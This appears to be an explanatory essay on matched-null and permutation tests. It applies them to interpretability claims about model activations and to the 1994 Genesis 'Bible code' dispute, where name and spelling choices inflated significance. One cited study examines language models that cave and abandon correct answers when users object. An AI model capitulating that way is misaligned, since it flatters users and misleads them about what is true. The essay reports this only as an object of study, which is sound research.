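# Testing Hidden Signals in Model Activations Against Matched Nulls: What the Bible Code Dispute Shows

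## Hidden signals, chance and null ensembles

A matched-null test checks whether a pattern in data reflects something real. The analyst scores the pattern, makes many copies of the data that are randomised to remove it, scores the copies in the same way, and sees whether the real data stand out. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, often rely on such tests because they search for signals among the enormous number of values that a network computes while processing an input, and a search that wide nearly always finds some pattern.

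*Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis* (Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg, 1994) offered evidence of this form for words hidden at equal letter spacings in the Hebrew text, at a claimed significance level of 0.00002. *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues, 1999) granted for the sake of argument that "something interesting is going on", but argued that it came from the experimenters' own choices of data and design. The dispute is an example of how a result can pass a strict randomisation test for the wrong reason.

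### Activations, and three kinds of claim about them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. In a language model, the sort of network behind a chatbot, the input is text split into words and word fragments (tokens), and the output is a prediction of the next token. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes. The word can refer to a single number or to a vector, an ordered list of them. Activations change with the input, unlike weights, which are numbers fixed during training.

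Researchers often take activations from the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that a language model is a stack of layers, and that the residual stream holds one vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output. The vector at any depth is therefore a sum of all the earlier layers' outputs.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so looking for the one number in these vectors that goes up for French, or for fraud, mostly fails. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, nearly at right angles to the others. A direction here is a set of weights, one for each number in the vector. Researchers therefore look for directions, and they make three common kinds of claim about what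 they find.

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes a probe as a simple model, often a linear or logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. For example, they could run a thousand film reviews through a network, save the activations, train the probe on the activations and labels (positive or negative) for some of the reviews, and test it on the rest. If the probe does better than guessing, the activations carry information about the label.

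**A direction changes behaviour.** Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied what happens when a user tells a language model that its correct answer is wrong. They averaged the activations from episodes where the model kept its answer, did the same for episodes where it caved, and subtracted the first average from the second to get a vector pointing towards caving. Researchers can steer a model by adding such a vector to its activations as it runs, or ablate the direction by removing the part of the activations that lies along it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), such interventions are among the most direct ways to tell a cause of the behaviour from a correlate.

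**A feature matches a concept.** Here the researcher doesn't name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The researcher then looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "coffee". How such features relate to human concepts is still an open question, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) calls it an important one.

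All three produce a score, which is the probe's accuracy, the change in behaviour, or how much more often the feature fires on coffee than on other things. The score means little unless we know how large it would be if there were no signal.

### Shuffling the labels

The null hypothesis is that the claimed signal is absent. Researchers usually can't calculate what scores to expect from activations if the null hypothesis is true, so they create cases in which it is. The simplest method is to keep the texts and activations, shuffle the labels at random, and rerun the whole analysis, including probe training. Any link that remains between activations and labels is due to chance. The results of many such runs form a null ensemble. This method is the permutation test, which *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) traces back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1935.

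Five texts and five labels, one label to a text, can be paired in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, including the true pairing. Suppose we score all 120 with the same formula and the true pairing comes second. Two pairings then score at least as well as the true one, counting the true one itself, so the p-value, also known as the permutation rank, is 2/120, or about 0.017. If the labels have nothing to do with the texts, the true pairing is equally likely to take any of the 120 ranks, so it has a 2 in 120 chance of finishing in the top two.

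Even first place would have given a p-value no lower than 1/120, about 0.008. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that, in general, the p-value for n items cannot be smaller than one divided by the number of ways to order them. Three texts allow only six pairings, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.17, which is too high to be convincing.

Large samples have the opposite trouble. Twenty texts allow more than two quintillion pairings, so analysts draw some number B of random shuffles and compute:

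p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

The 1 stands for the real arrangement. It is one of the arrangements that could have come up if the labels meant nothing, and it scores at least as well as itself, so it belongs in both counts. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, suggest thinking of it as the "identity permutation", the shuffle that leaves everything in place.

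With B shuffles, p can therefore never fall below 1/(B + 1), however strong the result. The minimum is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used as its score the largest gap in average activation between two groups of inputs, over all the features in an SAE. The real labels gave 31.55 and the shuffled ones averaged 1.43. None of 200 shuffles reached the real score, so p was 1/201, reported as p < 0.005. A score just above the highest shuffled one would have given the same p-value, so the size of the difference between the real and shuffled scores is worth reporting separately.

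Phipson and Smyth show that leaving out the 1 is a mistake, even though dividing the count of better shuffles by B gives an unbiased estimate of the p-value one would get from infinitely many shuffles. If there is no signal, the real score is as likely as any of the B null scores to be the highest, so it ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1). Each time that happens, the formula without the 1 gives a p-value of exactly zero, which passes any threshold. In their genetics example, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each gives about 30 genes a p-value of zero even if none has a real effect. No correction for the number of tests can fix this, since zero multiplied by 30,000 is still zero. The arithmetic would be the same for 30,000 SAE features.

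A subtler mistake is to use only some of the possible shuffles. An analyst comparing treated with untreated patients might keep only the "balanced" shuffles, in which each new group contains half of each old one, because they seem the most thoroughly mixed. This test rejects true null hypotheses too often. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) proves that the usual test is valid when the allowed shuffles form a group in the mathematical sense, which the balanced shuffles do not. In such a group, undoing any allowed shuffle, or performing two in a row, gives another allowed shuffle.

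### Exchangeability and matched controls

The fair draw in the five-text example assumed exchangeability, which means that if there is no signal, the real arrangement was no more likely than any shuffled one to score well. Strictly, a permutation test tests this assumption. A small p-value is evidence that the real arrangement was more likely to score well than the shuffled ones, but the reason may have nothing to do with the signal of interest.

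In the capitulation study, Aamir and Bin Adil used only questions that had produced both outcomes, and they shuffled the labels "caved" and "held" only among episodes of the same question. They did this to control for difficulty, since the model would be expected to cave more often on harder questions. If they had shuffled labels across all episodes, caving would have clustered on hard questions in the real data but not in the shuffled data. A direction that merely separated hard questions from easy ones would then have fit the real labels better than any shuffled ones.

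That is a matched control, a randomised version that keeps every property of the original except the one the claim is about. This one keeps the questions, their difficulty and the number of times the model caved on each, and breaks only the link between particular episodes and their outcomes. Other designs match different properties. *SteerCheck* (2026) flips signs at random within matched pairs, and its inference depends on exchangeability within each pair. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses both a shuffled-label control and a random direction with typical activation geometry, because the two test different things.

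Complete matching is hard, though. Users in the capitulation study objected with plain doubt, an appeal to an expert, distress, or other people's opinions. Some of these objections made the model cave more often than others, so the outcome was correlated with the wording of the objection even within a single question. Signs of this appeared in the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. First-layer heads have barely begun to process the text and cannot encode whether the model is about to cave. Yet in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the eight models tested, 57% of them beat their own shuffled-label thresholds, presumably because they were picking up the words of the prompt.

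### What a null test could certify

Someone who says that a null test certifies a signal could mean that chance did not produce the score, that no more ordinary cause produced it, or that the signal means what the researcher says it means. In practice, one of these claims can be true when another is false.

The p-value is meant to rule out chance, and it does so if the arrangements are exchangeable under the null hypothesis and the analyst fixed the scoring formula before seeing the data. An analyst who tries several formulas and reports the best has run a different experiment from the one the p-value was calculated for.

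Ruling out more ordinary causes takes a better-chosen comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got "significant" brain responses from a standard analysis. In the paper's own experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the results for the real BERT were not statistically distinguishable from those for the copies at any layer. The real BERT's activations did carry information about the reviews, so the probes' success was not luck, but the random copies' activations carried such information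 too. The paper's discussion of a similar result for parts of speech suggests that much of the information is already present in the input tokens and is preserved through random layers. A probe that beats guessing is therefore weak evidence that training taught the network anything about sentiment.

Establishing what a signal means is harder still. A property can be readable from a network's activations without affecting its output, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) gives this as the reason to test steering as well as readout. Aamir and Bin Adil scored directions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen caving episode scores higher than a randomly chosen holding one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). In Qwen2.5-7B the direction scored 0.778, and ablating it cut the rate at which the model dropped correct answers from 17.8% to 13.0%. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B the direction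 scored 0.632, above the shuffle threshold of 0.580, so it passed the null test, but ablating it had no detectable effect.

The paper's conclusion that the smaller model's direction "does nothing" is a bit strong. The confidence interval runs from a drop of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.1, so an effect as large as the one in the 7B model is still possible. Llama-3.1-8B is the better example. Its direction scored 0.710 against a threshold of 0.602, and the interval after ablation runs from a drop of 2.0 points to a rise of 4.8, which excludes an effect as large as the 7B model's. Even there, 13% of the model's responses had collapsed into repetition, with and without the ablation.

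*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) finds the same gap for SAE features, on a larger sample. The researchers matched a feature to a concept if the concept appeared among the feature's activations at more than four times its base rate. This criterion rejected all 16 fake features they tried, which included random directions and scrambled features. They then subtracted each of the most strongly matched real features from the model's activations to test whether predictions of its concept worsened more than other predictions. Of the 405 features they could test, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity but different concepts.

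So the match was informative, but it still failed to predict the effect more than half the time. The ablation test may be responsible for some of those failures. In two of the four model setups, it could not reliably detect even directions built to influence the concept. In the other two, it detected 90% of those directions, and 40% of the real features passed. A different test of the same claim, switching a feature on where it is normally inactive, supported the claim for 65% of the features.

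## How the 1994 Genesis test worked and where its shuffle was unfair

Witztum and colleagues ran the same kind of permutation test as in the five-text example, with rabbis in place of the texts and their dates of birth or death in place of the labels. If Genesis contains no code, a rabbi's name should lie no closer to his own dates than to anyone else's. Most of the procedure was devoted to defining "closer" for words that a reader can find only by skipping letters.

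### Words at equal intervals

An equidistant letter sequence (ELS) is a word whose letters stand at equal intervals in a text once the spaces are removed. An ELS with start n, skip d and length k occupies positions n, n + d, n + 2d and so on, up to n + (k − 1)d. In "This is a test", for example, every fourth letter starting from the first spells "tie". The skip can also be negative, so stepping back one letter at a time from the tenth gives "set".

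If eleven letters contain two extra words, a whole book will contain an enormous number. Genesis has 78,064 Hebrew letters, and *The Torah Codes* (Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay, 1998) counted 56,769 ELSs in it for the four-letter word "Torah" alone. One of them starts at the first T in the book and has a skip of 50. A rabbi named Weissmandel had noticed it and similar patterns decades earlier.

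The 1994 claim was about pairs of words. Suppose we write a text in rows of equal length. In rows of four letters, "This is a test" becomes THIS, ISAT, EST, and "tie" runs down the first column. Witztum and Rips imagined joining the right end of each row to the left end of the row below, so that the text winds around a cylinder in a single line. Letters that are far apart in the text can then be neighbours on the cylinder. For example, if each row has 158 letters, each letter is directly above the one 158 places later in the text.

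On cylinders like this, ELSs for related Hebrew words, such as "hammer" and "anvil", often seemed to appear close together. That alone isn't impressive, because other texts contain such pairs too. McKay and colleagues found "mail" and "bombs" close together in the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, using rows of 158 letters. The question was whether Genesis had more of these close pairs than chance would produce.

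### From two hidden words to one number

To answer that question, Witztum and colleagues needed a closeness score for any two words w and w′. This score, c(w,w′), takes some work to compute.

The test starts with one ELS of each word, written on a cylinder with a given row length. It adds three squared distances: between successive letters of the first word, between successive letters of the second, and between the two words at their nearest point. The sum is small when both words are compact and near each other, so its reciprocal is large. The test repeats this calculation for up to twenty row lengths, obtained by dividing each word's skip by each whole number from 1 to 10, and adds the reciprocals. At these row lengths, the letters of a word line up almost vertically.

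Most words have several ELSs. The calculation uses the ones with small skips, up to a limit at which a random text would contain about ten ELSs of the word. It gives a pair of ELSs more weight if, over a large part of the text, neither word has an ELS with a smaller skip. In the example, the ELS for "hammer" has the smallest skip of any for that word in Genesis, and the ELS for "anvil" has the smallest for its word in a stretch covering 71% of the book. Adding the weighted values for all pairs of ELSs gives a raw closeness for the two words.

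The raw closeness depends on how long the words are and how common their letters are, so it can't be compared between pairs of words. The last step corrects for this by using near misses as controls. Each of the last three gaps in a word can be up to two letters too long or too short, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 spacing patterns, including the perfectly even one. The program looks for both words in each pattern and computes their raw closeness. The score c(w,w′) is the share of patterns that give at least as much closeness as the even one, so small scores mean close words, and the best possible score is 1/125, or 0.008.

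This is itself a small rank test. Bar-Natan, McKay and Sternberg (1998), in *On the Witztum-Rips-Rosenberg Sample of Nations*, give the example of Rabbi Shlomo Luria. One form of his name scores 4/125 with the date of his death, 12 Kislev, meaning that only three of the uneven patterns did as well as the even one. Many pairs have no score because one of the words has no ELS in range or fewer than ten patterns give a result.

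### The rabbis and the four statistics

Witztum and colleagues chose the rabbis from a Hebrew reference work, the *Encyclopedia of Great Men in Israel*. Their first list had 34 men whose entries ran to at least three columns and gave a date of birth or death. They then drew up a second list, of 32 men with entries of one and a half to three columns, to avoid "any conceivable appearance of having fitted the tests to the data". They published a significance test only for the second list.

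Each rabbi had between one and eleven appellations, the names, titles and acronyms by which people knew him. Hebrew dates are written in letters, and the experiment used up to six ways of writing each day and month. Pairing the 102 appellations with their rabbis' dates gave about 300 word pairs, of which 163 had a defined score.

The next step was to turn these scores into one number for the whole list. If N is the number of defined scores and m is the number that are 0.2 or lower, the first statistic is:

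P1 = Σ C(N, i) (1/5)^i (4/5)^(N−i), summed from i = m to i = N

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. If the scores were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have a one in five chance of being 0.2 or lower, and P1 would be the probability of getting m or more scores that low.

The second statistic uses the product of all the scores, X:

P2 = X × [1 + (−ln X) + (−ln X)²/2! + … + (−ln X)^(N−1)/(N−1)!]

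Under the same assumptions, P2 would be the probability of a product as small as X. The sum in brackets corrects for how small a product of many numbers below 1 tends to be. For example, scores of 0.1 and 0.2 have a product of 0.02, but P2 is about 0.098, because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have a product that small nearly 10% of the time.

P3 and P4 are the same two formulas, applied after removing all appellations of the form "Rabbi X".

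Of 163 independent, evenly spread scores, we'd expect about 33 to be 0.2 or lower. Harold Gans, a former mathematician at the US National Security Agency who defended the codes, put the actual count at 6.15 standard deviations above expectation, which works out at 64. McKay's *Brief notes on Gans' Primer* contains Gans's defence with a critic's replies inserted.

In preprints from 1986 and 1987, Witztum and colleagues presented such figures as real probabilities, including a P2 of 1.15 × 10⁻⁹ for the second list, or about one in 870 million. This was a mistake because the scores aren't independent. By 1994 they treated P1 to P4 only as indicators of overall closeness and used shuffling to find out how unusual the values were.

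### A million pairings and six other texts

There are 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, ways to match 32 rabbis with 32 sets of dates. Witztum and colleagues drew 999,999 of them at random, computed all four statistics for each, and ranked the true pairing among the resulting million. It came 453rd on P1, 5th on P2, 570th on P3 and 4th on P4, so only three shuffles beat it on P4.

Choosing the smallest of four p-values overstates the evidence, so Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg applied the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of four p-values falls below a given threshold is at most four times the chance for a single one. Multiplying 0.000004 by 4 gives 0.000016, or 1 in 62,500. The abstract rounds this to 0.00002, and later writers usually quote it as 1 in 60,000.

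McKay and colleagues, who criticized the test, confirmed its arithmetic. They ran 200 million shuffles and estimated permutation ranks of 1.9 in a million for P2 and 0.68 in a million for P4. If anything, the published figures understated the result's statistical significance.

Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg also ran the same list of rabbis, with the same shuffles, through six control texts. A scientist who had read an early version suggested *War and Peace*, and they used the opening of the Hebrew translation, cut to the length of Genesis. A referee asked for two versions of Genesis with the words shuffled and for another early Hebrew text, for which they used Isaiah. They added one version of Genesis with the letters shuffled and one with the verses shuffled. The table gives the true pairing's rank out of a million for each text.

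| Text | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 453 | 5 | 570 | 4 |
| Genesis, letters shuffled | 619,140 | 681,451 | 364,859 | 573,861 |
| Genesis, words shuffled | 883,770 | 516,098 | 900,642 | 630,269 |
| Genesis, words shuffled within each verse | 321,071 | 275,741 | 488,949 | 491,116 |
| Genesis, verses shuffled | 211,777 | 519,115 | 410,746 | 591,503 |
| Isaiah | 899,830 | 932,868 | 929,840 | 946,261 |
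| *War and Peace* | 748,183 | 363,481 | 580,307 | 277,103 |

None of the control texts came close to significance. The version with shuffled verses had the best rank among them, 211,777, which gives a p-value of 0.847 after the Bonferroni correction. For the other five texts, the corrected figure is above 1.

These were good controls by the standards of the time, though some match Genesis more closely than others. Shuffling the letters keeps only their frequencies. Shuffling words within verses keeps each verse's vocabulary in its place in the book, and shuffling whole verses changes only their order. Isaiah and *War and Peace* are real Hebrew texts in their natural order. If the scoring method had strongly favoured the true pairing in any Hebrew text, or in any text with the letter frequencies of Genesis, at least one of the six controls should have shown it. The controls could not show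 whether someone had chosen the rabbis' appellations to do well in Genesis, because names chosen that way would not be expected to do well in Isaiah.

So the claim passed the matched controls that referees and readers thought to ask for, as well as a permutation test with a million entries and a fresh sample.

### The test that Diaconis proposed

Persi Diaconis, a statistician then at Harvard, had been pressing for a proper test since 1986. In a letter that December, he asked for "a fresh experiment on fresh famous people" and for comparing the distances with those found after a "randomly chosen cyclic shift" of the dates. A cyclic shift moves every date down the list by the same number of places, and dates that pass the bottom return to the top.

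According to McKay and colleagues, the 1987 preprint supplied the second list, of 32 new rabbis, but not the 1994 test. It gave distances for a single shift of the dates, which was not random because each rabbi got the next rabbi's dates. It again presented the statistics as probabilities.

Around 1988, Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg submitted a shortened paper to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where the game theorist Robert Aumann handled it. In 1990 Diaconis proposed a different test to Aumann. The test can be laid out as a table with a row for each rabbi's appellations and a column for each rabbi's dates. Each cell holds one number that summarises how close all the appellations in its row are to all the dates in its column. The true pairing is the diagonal, and a shuffle reorders the columns. Each rabbi therefore contributes one number to each pairing, however many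 appellations he has.

The published test skips the summarising step and pools the scores of all the word pairs, so a rabbi with eleven appellations and two dates can contribute dozens of scores while another contributes one or two. Bar-Hillel and colleagues call this test "an inferior variation of Diaconis's proposal".

The two sides also disputed who had specified the test. Gans maintained that Diaconis had specified it and had approved the remaining details when Aumann handed over a letter in September 1990. McKay replied with a recorded interview in which Aumann said that the procedure in Diaconis's letter "is not what they did", and that Diaconis had not been aware of this. Aumann's account is hard to dismiss because he supported the research, though Witztum has challenged the critics' history, as the web page *Statistical Science publishes Bible Codes Refutation* notes.

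Who designed the test matters because the second list had existed since 1987. Unless a referee designed the test, the experimenters could have fitted it to data they already had, whether or not they did.

Diaconis also asked for a third sample in 1990, and Witztum and his colleagues refused. The *Proceedings* rejected the paper. Gans says the referees' reasons concerned the paper's scientific interest, not its validity, and that the result easily beat the 1 in 1,000 threshold Diaconis had set for publication.

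When the paper appeared in *Statistical Science* in 1994, the editor, Robert Kass, introduced it by saying that the referees were "baffled" and offered it to readers as "a challenging puzzle", which fell short of endorsing it. Bar-Hillel and colleagues quote him as later telling a reporter, "I'd be very surprised to see any statistician believe any of ..."

### Why the pairings were not on equal terms

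The 1994 test's null hypothesis was that the true pairing was equally likely to rank anywhere among the 32! pairings. McKay and colleagues accept that this makes sense before anyone has looked at the lists, provided there is no reason to expect a link between names and dates. But once the lists are fixed, some pairings are more likely than others to produce a very low P2, even in a text with no code.

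Pairings differ in how many word pairs they produce. Suppose one rabbi has six appellations and six ways of writing his dates, while another has two appellations and three ways of writing his. Matching each rabbi with his own dates gives 6 × 6 + 2 × 3 = 42 word pairs, while swapping their dates gives 6 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 30. In the real list, the true pairing gave more word pairs than about 98% of all shuffles, because rabbis with many appellations also tended to have many ways of writing their dates. Perhaps some men were better documented than others. This difference has nothing to do with Genesis, since we can count the word pairs from the list alone.

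Extra word pairs would do no harm if the scores were independent, because the formula for P2 allows for their number. But scores that share a word are related. For example, an appellation's scores with different dates all depend on how many ELSs the appellation has and where they are.

A single score of 0.1 gives a P2 of 0.1. In the extreme case where an appellation's scores with two forms of a date always agree, a second 0.1 adds no information, yet P2 falls to 0.056. A third lowers it to 0.032. Repetition also pushes high scores higher, so a score of 0.9 gives a P2 of 0.9 once and 0.98 when repeated. Pairings with more word pairs have more room for such repetition, so we might expect their P2 to swing further in both directions, but only the swings towards zero help a pairing finish in the top five out of a million.

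The real correlations are weaker and more complicated than this, and McKay and colleagues say the effect of the true pairing's size is "hard to pin down". Pairings also differ in the lengths of the words they bring together and in the letters those words contain.

Their analogy is a long-jump competition on a gusty day. The contest is fair in the sense that each athlete has the same chance of a helpful wind, but the winner may owe the victory to the wind, so the result is weaker evidence of who jumps best than it seems. Similarly, before the lists existed, the true pairing may have had no better chance than any other of being favoured, but the lists that Witztum and his colleagues actually used may have favoured it. A low permutation rank could then reflect the list of words rather than the text.

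This failure of exchangeability is easier to see in a later experiment by Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg, which matched the names of biblical nations with phrases such as "language of Canaan". Every phrase contains the name it belongs with. Bar-Natan and colleagues point out that a computer could therefore pick the true pairing out of a billion shuffles just by comparing the words, without searching any text. Letters tend to cluster in natural prose, which brings words that share letters closer together and so favours the true pairing.

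They checked how permutation ranks behaved in this experiment by trying 136 prefixes, such as "language of", in ten control texts. A few texts gave ranks spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1, as they should be without a signal. Others gave ranks heavily skewed towards one end or the other. Some of the skew probably arises because the 136 ranks for a text all involve the same nations and so aren't independent. The skew is still a reason to doubt that a rank of a few in a billion means what it appears to mean.

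Two experiments give more direct evidence about the rabbis. Gans scrambled the letters within every word in a related experiment that paired the rabbis with cities. The ranks from thirty such runs were consistent with an even spread (p = 0.4). McKay had earlier done nearly the same with the rabbis and dates of the 1994 experiment, scrambling only the dates, and found that the ranks departed from an even spread (nominal p = 0.000000000003). If the test were fair for that list, nonsense dates should give evenly spread ranks. McKay concedes, though, that nobody had run enough trials to learn what happens at the extreme low end, where the published result lies.

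### How much the flaw could explain

Gans argued that size could not explain the result, and suggested checking this by comparing the true pairing only with shuffles that have at least as many word pairs. On P4, this improved the true pairing's rank from 72 in 100 million to 28 in 100 million. McKay objected that the critics were worried about an advantage over smaller pairings, which a comparison with larger ones cannot test because the effect of size need not always go in the same direction.

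McKay is right that the effect of size need not be steady, but Gans's check is better than he allows. It removes the smaller pairings, and the true pairing still ranks near the top. If size were responsible, pairings about as large as the true one would need an advantage over larger ones as well as smaller ones, which is possible but rather odd.

Shuffles of exactly the same size make a fairer comparison. McKay had tried this in a 1997 draft, and the rank on P2 weakened from 5 to 127 in a million. According to Gans, a later draft dropped the figure and mentioned possible errors in the data. If the figure is right, it suggests that the mismatch in size made the P2 result look about 24 times stronger than it should have, though a rank of 127 in a million still needs explaining.

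Gans also asked why a broken test would give ordinary results in all the control texts. McKay answered that a faulty method need not go wrong every time, only more often than it should. Suppose the flaw made a 1 in 60,000 result a hundred times more likely, or 1 in 600. Six control texts would then have only about a 1% chance of including such a result. The controls could therefore rule out a method that nearly always favours the true pairing, but they were unlikely to reveal one that occasionally favours it strongly.

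Diaconis's proposed design avoids most of the problem because every pairing has one number per rabbi. McKay and colleagues ran it in two versions, filling each cell of the table with either the average or the smallest of the scores. Using the smallest score may still somewhat favor cells with many word pairs, which have more chances at a low one. Both versions gave results hundreds of times weaker than the published method did.

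A p-value hundreds of times larger than 0.000016 is still below 0.05, the usual threshold in everyday research, so a fairer shuffle would have left the finding much weaker but still significant. The critics likewise wrote that they could not establish these problems as an adequate "explanation" of the result. McKay later added that the flaws in the method probably contributed, and that it was up to those claiming a miracle to rule them out.

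### A result that rests on a few names

Another weakness of the method is that P2 and P4 depend on the product of all the scores, which a few very small scores can dominate. If one score changes from 0.5 to the minimum of 0.008, the product becomes about 60 times smaller. P1 only counts how many scores are 0.2 or lower, so the same change adds one to the count. This may partly explain why the true pairing ranked about a hundred times better on P2 and P4 than on P1 and P3.

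McKay and colleagues measured how much the result depended on a few rabbis and appellations. Removing the four rabbis who contributed most weakens the significance level from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. One of the 102 appellations accounts for a factor of 10, and removing the five most influential weakens the result by a factor of 860. Neither these rabbis nor these appellations stand out historically from the rest of the list.

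These figures show how little it would take to produce the result without a real code. Whoever compiled the list had to decide which of a rabbi's many appellations to include and how to spell them, and a handful of those decisions could change the significance level a thousandfold. The figures don't refute the code, because removing the strongest cases would weaken any result, including a genuine one. A real effect could also appear in only some cases, and Witztum and his colleagues never claimed that every name would lie near its date.

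## How choices of names and spellings could produce the result

The 1994 test shuffled the dates among the rabbis but kept each rabbi's appellations fixed. Suppose a compiler can spell a rabbi's surname in two ways, and in Genesis one spelling scores 0.05 with the date of his death while the other scores 0.7. A compiler who knows this and picks the first, closer spelling improves the true pairing's score. The shuffled pairings don't improve on average, because they match that spelling with other rabbis' dates, and the compiler didn't pick it for its closeness to those dates. After a few dozen such choices, the true pairing will score better than nearly every shuffled one, even if Genesis contains no code.

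The 1994 shuffles started from a finished list, so they could not detect the effect of choices made while compiling it. Running more shuffles wouldn't fix this, and neither would Diaconis's fairer way of scoring them. In a valid test, someone would have to choose the spellings that best suit each set of shuffled dates before computing its score, so that the null ensemble went through the same process as the real data.

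### What the second list left open

The second list of rabbis was supposed to prevent this. Gans calls any detail that carried over unchanged from the first list "list 1 - fixed", such as the edition of Genesis, the formula for closeness and the three ways of writing a date. If those details really were unchanged, nobody could have adjusted them to suit the second list. The encyclopedia determined which rabbis belonged on the second list, apart from a few mistakes.

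But new rabbis need new appellations, which the first list couldn't supply. Bar-Hillel and colleagues illustrate the problem with English names. One Robert is known as Bob and another isn't, and no rule can determine which, so somebody has to know the facts and decide what to include. Hebrew adds further choices because writers differ in how they use vowel letters, articles and abbreviations. According to McKay and colleagues, the experiment used far fewer than half of the appellations its rabbis were known by.

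Analytic freedom is the range of defensible choices that an experiment's stated rules leave open. The danger is tuning, in which researchers favour, deliberately or not, the choices that strengthen the result.

According to the 1994 paper, Shlomo Zalman Havlin, a bibliographer at Bar-Ilan University, prepared the appellations using a computer search of the Responsa database, a large collection of rabbinical writings. But the list omits many appellations that are in the database and includes some that are not. Havlin later wrote that the lists rested on "my own personal judgment" as well as on the database, in a statement quoted in *Concerning Witztum's response to our article*.

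The earliest records are vaguer. In a lecture from about 1985, Rips said of the names, "We took every possible variation we could think of", and didn't mention Havlin. The preprints of 1986 and 1987 thank Havlin only for "valuable advices". These records don't show that anyone chose names based on their scores, but they leave no written protocol from the time to check the list against.

### The arithmetic of choice

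If a single analysis has probability a of reaching some significance level by luck, then m independent analyses all miss it with probability (1 − a)^m. The chance that at least one reaches it is therefore:

1 − (1 − a)^m

At the usual 0.05 level, fourteen tries give a better than even chance of a false positive. A false positive is likely even at a one-in-a-million level if the experimenter has twenty yes-or-no choices, because these produce 2^20, or 1,048,576, versions of the experiment. Putting a = 0.000001 and m = 1,048,576 into the formula gives about a 65% chance of at least one false positive. The same formula is the starting point for judging a search over a network's layers and features.

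The versions of a word list are not independent, though. Two lists that differ in one spelling share all their other words and will usually get similar scores, so a million overlapping versions give fewer chances of a lucky result than a million separate experiments. The true probability for twenty choices is therefore below 65%. If every version gave the same score, it would still be one in a million.

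Overlap also makes a good version much easier to find. If a million experiments were unrelated, someone would have to run most of them to have a decent chance of success. Because the lists overlap, the compiler can instead compare the two spellings of one name, keep the better one and move on to the next, reaching one of the best of the million lists after twenty comparisons.

Gans and McKay disagree over how to correct for this. Gans would multiply the p-value by the number of experiments, including unreported ones, so 499 unreported failures would turn 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 20. McKay accepts this for separate experiments but gives an example where it corrects far too little. Ten rabbis each have a choice of appellation, and the better option for each halves the p-value. Ten private trials reveal the better options, and using all ten divides the official p-value by 2^10, or 1,024. If the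 official p-value is then 1 in 10,000, Gans's rule multiplies it by eleven and gives about 1 in 900, while the real figure is about 1 in 10.

McKay is right, and the example is plausible, because five appellations account for a factor of 860 in the real experiment. He also describes a demonstration with the birth dates of Jacob's twelve sons, on which sources disagree. By choosing among about a dozen sources and using the full form of one month's name, the critics got a result of 1 in 17,200 in a randomised text that Witztum and his colleagues had used as a control.

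### Appellations for *War and Peace*

To find out whether the second list had left enough freedom to produce the result, Dror Bar-Natan and McKay set out to tune it to a different book, using the 1994 control text from *War and Peace*. They kept 83 of the appellations, dropped 20 and added 29. Many of the changes just replaced one spelling with another. For example, they used a different common spelling of "Horowitz" and wrote "Oppenheim" with two yods instead of one.

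The new list reached a significance level of one in a million in *War and Peace*, where Bar-Hillel and colleagues report that it ranked 12th among ten million pairings. It gave nothing of interest in Genesis.

This shows that changing a few dozen names is enough to produce the result, even with all the overlap between versions. The formula alone leaves that question open. Bar-Hillel and colleagues add that manipulating one list doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the other, but their demonstration does remove the assurance that the second list was supposed to give.

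It matters whether the new list was as good as the old one. Menachem Cohen, a Bible scholar at Bar-Ilan, saw "no essential difference" between them for this purpose and thought Havlin's list had "no scientific basis". A rabbi who inspected both lists called them "equally appalling".

### Did the list follow rules?

Witztum answered in *A Refutation Refuted* (1998) that Havlin had followed rules that predated the first list, and that the *War and Peace* list succeeded only by breaking them. Several of the rules are reasonable. An acronym counts as an appellation if people pronounce it, as they do "Rambam", but not if it is only written shorthand. An acronym that several rabbis shared is assigned to the most important of them. Foreign names follow "grammatical" Hebrew spelling, with no extra vowel letters, so Oppenheim is spelled with one yod.

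The second part of *A Refutation Refuted* goes through the critics' changes one by one. Witztum counts eight added names as abbreviations that nobody pronounces and another eight as "complete fabrications". One of these was a version of "the second Raavad". A reference book had numbered several rabbis who shared the acronym Raavad, and Witztum made the seemingly fair objection that such a number is no more part of a man's name than his entry number in an encyclopedia.

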